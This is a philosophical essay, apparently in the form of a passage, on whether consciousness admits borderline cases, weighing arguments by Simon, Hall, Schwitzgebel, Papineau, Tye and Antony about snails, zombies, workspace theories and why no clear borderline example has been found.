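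The thesis comes from Simon's view that vagueness is partly a matter of how speakers ought to respond to a case. Perhaps they ought to withhold judgement about whether Al is tall, or be careful about what they infer, and they ought to do so *because* he is 5 feet 10. Saul Kripke raised the possibility that nothing settles what "plus" means for sums nobody has ever done. "Plus" would then be indeterminate, but most of us would not call it vague. Simon suggests that this is because ordinary speakers could not be sensitive to the indeterminacy.

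Now suppose that a purely physical or functional description could show why the snail was a borderline case of consciousness. Simon argues that this leads to a contradiction if zombies are conceivable:

1. A speaker who knew the description and all the rules for using "conscious" could deduce that the snail was a borderline case.
2. A borderline case is not determinately a zombie, so she could deduce that not everything is determinately a zombie.
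3. If zombies are conceivable, nobody could deduce this from physical facts and rules of usage alone.

So there is no such description. For the first step, Simon also assumes that the responses suited to borderline cases are suited to nothing else. The argument requires only that we cannot rule out zombies by reasoning from physical information alone, which many materialists accept. It does not require that zombies could exist.

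The argument excludes most examples philosophers have offered. One is a message that reaches almost enough systems in the brain to count as broadcast. Another is a series of brains whose neurons are further and further apart, with tiny devices relaying the signals between them. The argument also excludes fish and slugs if we describe only their nervous systems and behaviour.

Descriptions that mention experience face other problems. Suppose that a patient definitely either feels pain or feels nothing, and that it is vague which. Mogensen described the man with the half-silicon brain in a similar way. The patient would then be a borderline case of consciousness. Simon replies that we now need a description that shows why she is a borderline case of pain, which is just as hard to find. Describing someone in the state between sleeping and waking that Italians call *dormiveglia* does not help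 either, because consciousness could still stop at an exact moment.

Simon allows two exceptions to his argument. The first is Russellian monism, which holds that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that consciousness depends on what matter is like in itself. If this is right, people might one day develop concepts of what matter is like in itself and use them to describe borderline cases. Second, "conscious" might be indeterminate without being vague, as "plus" might be. It could then be neither determinately true nor determinately false that a snail is conscious, and that would be enough to make the snail a borderline being. So even if Simon's argument succeeds, it excludes only the kind of borderline being that competent speakers could recognise from a description.

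### Hall's objection to Simon

Hall argues that Simon's thesis is false of vague terms in general. Combined with Preclusion, it implies that it is never borderline what is borderline. The following is a reconstruction of how the two principles lead there. Let p be "Al is tall", and suppose that it is borderline whether he is. By Simon's thesis, a good enough description of Al would put a competent speaker in a position to know that it is borderline. By Preclusion, it is then not borderline whether it is borderline:

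∇p → ¬∇∇p

So far, ∇∇p could still be true of some men, as long as they are not borderline cases of "tall". But Simon's thesis applies to every predicate, including "borderline case of 'tall'". If ∇∇p were true of Al, a competent speaker could therefore come to know it. From the line above, she could then infer that Al is not a borderline case of "tall" (¬∇p). By Preclusion, knowing this would mean that it was not borderline whether he was one, which contradicts ∇∇p. So ∇∇p is never true of anyone.

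This is hard to accept, because the period when it was borderline whether one was still a child had no exact beginning. So Simon's thesis and Preclusion cannot both be true, and Hall keeps Preclusion. A philosopher who shared Dorr's doubts about Preclusion could keep Simon's thesis, and Hall would then need another reply to that thesis. Those doubts would not affect the four-line argument about the snail's self-knowledge, which does not use Preclusion.

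Simon might answer that he is concerned with which responses are appropriate, and does not claim that speakers always know which cases are borderline. Competent people can disagree, for instance, about whether "water" means a chemical kind or anything watery. But preclusion applies equally to a *fully* competent speaker who knows the rules. Simon suggests that such a speaker would be in a position to know which cases are borderline, and the argument about zombies depends on what she could deduce.

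A better defence would restrict the thesis to clear borderline cases. A man of 5 feet 10 would then need a description that shows why he is borderline, but a man of 5 feet 11¼ might not. This avoids Hall's objection, but the argument about zombies would then show only that there are no *clear* borderline cases of consciousness. Every borderline case of consciousness could still be a borderline case of being borderline. This weaker conclusion would help Hall more than Simon, because Hall is trying to explain why nobody has found a clear case.

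### What would it be like to be a borderline case?

Schwitzgebel replies to the feeling that borderline consciousness is inconceivable, which gives these arguments much of their appeal. We want to know what it would be like to be a snail before we accept that it is a borderline case, but being in a borderline state is not determinately like anything. If we imagine a dim sensation of dampness, we have imagined a conscious snail, and if we imagine nothing, we have imagined an unconscious one. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only determinately bald ones, which would hide any borderline cases that exist.

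David Papineau makes a related point in a review of Tye's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He starts with Nagel's observation that to imagine an experience from the inside, we put ourselves into a conscious state that resembles it. We imagine a toothache, for example, by having something a little like one. If the state we are trying to imagine is borderline conscious, our imagining would have to be borderline conscious to resemble it. It would then be borderline, at best, whether we had succeeded. Hall's argument implies a similar limit on knowing one's own borderline status.

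We can also understand things that we cannot picture. A schoolchild may protest that no number multiplied by itself could equal −1, since nobody can count 3*i* sheep, but mathematicians use such numbers and physicists state laws with them. Schwitzgebel thinks borderline consciousness is conceivable in this sense because the idea, unlike that of a four-sided triangle, contains no contradiction. It remains unfamiliar because people have rarely needed it. If borderline states mattered more in daily life, he says, we might have a word for them, such as "mizzy".

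This reply would fail if we could grasp the whole nature of consciousness by attending to it. Philip Goff holds that attending to an experience in the right way reveals its essence, and one might expect someone who knew the essence of consciousness to know whether it had borderline cases. Schwitzgebel doubts both that introspection reveals this much and that knowing a thing's essence tells us about its borderline cases. The essence of gold may be to have 79 protons in the nucleus, but someone can know this without knowing whether 79 protons held at an intermediate distance from one another would count as gold.

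Antony anticipated part of Schwitzgebel's reply. He considers the objection that we cannot conceive of borderline states because we cannot introspect them, and answers that a failure of introspection does not show that consciousness is vague. Schwitzgebel agrees. He believes in borderline cases for a different reason, which is that the physical basis of consciousness comes in degrees. He claims only that the failure of introspection doesn't show consciousness to be *sharp*. People in 1500 might have thought that there were intermediates between lead and gold and that nothing was halfway alive. The reverse is closer to the truth, yet they used "gold" and "alive" well enough to refer to real things.

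The reply works less directly against Simon, because he asks for a description that shows why the snail is borderline, not for an account of what it is like to be the snail. He thinks such descriptions must exist for any vague word, even if no one has found them. The disagreement is therefore about whether competent speakers must always be able to recognise borderline cases, or whether some might be discovered only through science. The example of life makes the second option attractive, since speakers in 1750 were not disposed to recognise viruses as borderline cases of living things. Simon discusses this example and takes seriously the possibility that "conscious" has hidden features that we would need new vocabulary to describe.

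### Why an observer would miss one

None of these replies explains why nobody has found an actual example. Hall's explanation is that a borderline being could not determinately know its own status from within, because the knowledge would have to be occurrent. Hall adds that nobody else could identify such a being with certainty, because any evidence that it was borderline would also fit its being fully conscious.

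Suppose a zoologist measures how widely signals spread through the snail's nervous system and gets a middling result. She also sees the snail stay in its shell until the rhythm in its monitor stops. She would expect both findings if the snail were a borderline case, but also if it were definitely conscious of a faint discomfort or felt nothing at all. She cannot be certain which is true, and by Hall's argument the snail could not help her find out.

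This half of the explanation sets too high a standard for a clear case. Everything you observe about your neighbour is consistent with her being a zombie, yet you know she is conscious. Nobody can be certain that a stone has no experiences, and panpsychists think even its particles have them, but most people still count stones as clearly unconscious. Since we have agreed examples of conscious and unconscious things without certainty about either, lack of certainty cannot explain why we have no agreed borderline examples.

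A better explanation is that theories of consciousness disagree much more about animals such as snails and crows than about people or stones. According to Schwitzgebel, if consciousness requires representing one's own mind in a sophisticated way, social mammals and birds might be borderline cases, and garden snails are presumably not conscious at all. If it requires flexible learning of the kind bees have and sea hares apparently lack, land snails and slugs might be the borderline cases instead, and a crow would presumably be clearly conscious. Almost every theory implies that waking adults are conscious, and apart from panpsychism almost none implies that stones are. We can therefore know whether people and stones are conscious without knowing which theory is right, but not whether snails are.

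This repair keeps Hall's conclusion that an observer would miss borderline cases, but the obstacle is no longer permanent, because it would disappear if scientists found the right theory.

### What a theory could pick out

Suppose researchers had the finished workspace theory of Schwitzgebel's example, on which a workspace of size X is enough for consciousness and one of size X−1000 is not. They could then look for animals or drowsy people with workspaces of size X−360 or X−742, and get used to thinking of these as in-between cases. Schwitzgebel suggests that even a sceptic might gradually stop feeling that she had to imagine such states from the inside before believing in them.

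The sceptic might object that the researchers had assumed what they needed to show. They would have confirmed their theory on clear cases, mainly people whose reports they could trust. They could learn from these cases that a workspace of size X is enough for consciousness and that one of size X−1000 is too small, but they could not rule out a sharp boundary at, say, X−500. They also could not find out by asking a patient with a workspace of size X−360, because her answer is the kind of evidence in doubt.

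The case for a borderline zone has to come from what the theory says consciousness is. If being conscious is just sharing information widely enough across the brain, and "widely enough" has no exact threshold, then being conscious has no exact threshold either. Biologists' attitude to viruses changed in a similar way. According to Papineau's review, many people in the nineteenth century would have said that nothing could be borderline alive, because it either had a vital force or it did not. Biologists later stopped believing in vital forces, without ever having detected half of one, and that removed the reason for denying that viruses could be borderline cases.

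Tye argues that consciousness cannot be treated like life in this respect. There turned out to be no vital force, but he says it would be absurd to conclude that there had never been any experience. Papineau answers that people could go on believing in experience and give up only the assumption that it is something over and above the physical processes.

In an example of this kind, Simon supposes that consciousness is identical to brain activity that oscillates at roughly 40 cycles per second. If it is borderline whether a creature's brain oscillates at roughly that rate, one could deduce that it is borderline whether the creature is conscious. (The identity must carry the vagueness over from one side to the other, not just match the clear cases.) Simon objects that the deduction relies on logic and a scientific discovery, not on the rules for using "conscious", so the description does not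 show why the case is borderline in his sense. But this does not matter to someone who only wants to know which creatures are borderline cases, since she could find out by learning the identity and measuring the oscillations.

An outside observer could therefore know, without being certain, that a particular snail was a borderline case, provided it was a clear borderline case. But she would first have to know that consciousness is nothing over and above something that comes in degrees. A dualist could look at the same measurements and suspect a hidden cut-off. Identifying borderline cases by theory requires an answer to the main dispute between Simon and the materialists, so it cannot settle that dispute.

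Artificial systems might one day supply many candidate borderline cases. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) notes that on Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, information in the human brain normally reaches all the systems that could use it or is not broadcast at all. But engineers could build a robot that sends some information to the part that controls walking and other information to the part that controls speech, with only a weak connection between them, so that it is indeterminate whether the robot has a workspace. If the robot then said "I am a borderline case," that would not settle whether it was one, because a language model can learn to produce that sentence from human writing about consciousness and might do so whether it was conscious, unconscious or in between. Even if the robot's statement did depend on its condition, it might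 reflect only how far information had spread within the robot. Engineers would need the right theory of consciousness to interpret the statement, and with that theory they could examine the workspace directly.

### What a sharp boundary would cost

The rival explanation, that consciousness is sharp, is much simpler. On this view, nobody has found a borderline case because there are none, and we find such cases hard to imagine because we understand consciousness correctly. Hall, Schwitzgebel and Papineau need several separate points to explain the same facts.

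But the simpler explanation may conflict with common theories of consciousness. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of the identity theory, functionalism and even dualism are false. On these theories, consciousness is a complex physical or functional property, or at least accompanies one, and such properties are vague. The theories could still be true if our concept is sharp but incorrect. Consciousness itself might be vague, much as life is vaguer than people once thought.

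Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* shows how the problem arises with an argument Tye gave in 2024. Suppose again that consciousness is oscillation near 40 cycles per second, but that it has to be sharp. It would then have to be a precise property, such as oscillation between 38.2 and 41.7 cycles per second. Infinitely many other precise ranges would fit just as well. They cannot all be consciousness, and nothing favours one over the others, so none of them is. If consciousness is not physical, it must have appeared at some point in evolution through a basic law of nature, as something entirely new and sharp arising from vague processes. Tye finds this hard to believe.

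Simon does not claim to solve this problem. He acknowledges that materialists already struggle to explain why the word "conscious" refers to one physical property and not another, and that his argument makes this harder. Someone confident in materialism could treat this as a reason to reject his thesis.

### Tye's compromise

In his 2021 book, Tye tried to keep something of both sides. *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* explains that Tye begins with what he calls a paradox. Consciousness must be vague if it depends on ordinary physical properties, but it cannot be vague, since we cannot conceive of a borderline case. His solution is consciousness*, the sharp element of consciousness that even quarks have. A quark is conscious* but not conscious, because a conscious state must also represent something in the right way.

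It is hard to explain how consciousness* gets from quarks to people. Tye proposes that it passes from the parts of a system to the whole when the parts form a representation that is "poised" to guide thought and action. He compares this to a play whose acts are all elegant, which is elegant as a whole only if the acts fit together in the right way. On his account, this is why people are conscious and rocks are not, although both consist of conscious* particles.

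Papineau objects in his review that it can be vague whether a representation is poised, as Tye admits. Suppose it is borderline whether the snail has any poised representations. If consciousness* is perfectly sharp, the snail as a whole either has it or lacks it, and it seems arbitrary which. But Tye had rejected materialism and Russellian monism because any sharp line would be arbitrary on either view. If he says instead that it is borderline whether the snail as a whole has consciousness*, then consciousness* is not sharp.

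P.D. Magnus, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, suggests that even the particles could pose a problem for Tye's view. He imagines that some particles in deep space lack consciousness* and that somebody spills a box of them on you, so that they replace some of your electrons. One or two replacements would presumably make no difference, but the effect of a thousand, or 10²³, is much less clear. Tye could say that a single particle with consciousness* is enough, but this seems ad hoc, as Schwitzgebel remarks of such answers.

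Tye does not provide the missing example either. He argues that honeybees are conscious and box jellyfish are not, so he could place a borderline animal somewhere between them. *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* points out that anyone who accepts both verdicts and rejects a sharp line could do the same, whether or not they accept consciousness*. Tye replies in the comments that the vagueness is in what a creature experiences. That may be right for someone listening to a fading tone, but for an animal between a jellyfish and a bee, the question is whether it experiences anything at all. If that is borderline, Tye has accepted the kind of case he found inconceivable.

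### How much should the failure count?

If consciousness is sharp, there are no genuine borderline cases, so the search for one was certain to fail. How strongly the failure supports sharpness therefore depends on how likely it was if consciousness is vague. Someone might start out thinking the two views equally probable. If she thinks the search had a 90 per cent chance of failing even if consciousness is vague, the failure should raise her confidence in sharpness only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If she thinks the chance was only 10 per cent, her confidence should rise to about 91 per cent.

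The higher figure seems nearer the truth. Snails and fetuses cannot tell us about themselves, and we cannot settle whether they are borderline cases from their bodies and behaviour until there is an agreed theory of consciousness. Human adults can talk, but they may pass through borderline states quickly and rarely. Schwitzgebel suggests in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* that the human workspace may make such states rare, just as a basketball hoop is designed so that it is rarely unclear whether the ball has gone through. If an adult who may have been in a borderline state says "I can't tell", several other explanations fit her answer equally well.

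None of these reasons depends on Hall's claim that occurrent states require consciousness. Even if that claim is false and some snails determinately know that they are borderline cases, we would not have found out, because we would not know how to interpret their behavior. Hall's argument adds a reason to expect that we would fail to find a clear case, but the failure would be unsurprising without it.

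The feeling that borderline consciousness is impossible is separate evidence from the lack of examples, and it deserves more weight. People conceived of black holes before they had seen one, so a lack of examples does not explain why borderline consciousness seems inconceivable. Schwitzgebel and Papineau suggest that it seems so because we try to imagine it from the inside, where every clear success is a clear experience. If that is right, we would have the same feeling whether consciousness was vague or sharp, and the feeling would tell us little. But their explanation does not apply to someone who still finds borderline consciousness absurd when she stops imagining what it is like and thinks only of a workspace of size X−360. She might be holding on to a mistaken idea that consciousness is something extra, as people once thought life was, or she might be right that it is.

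So the lack of clear examples should hardly trouble a materialist. It also gives someone undecided little reason to think that consciousness has no borderline cases, though she may reasonably give some weight to the feeling that it can't have any.
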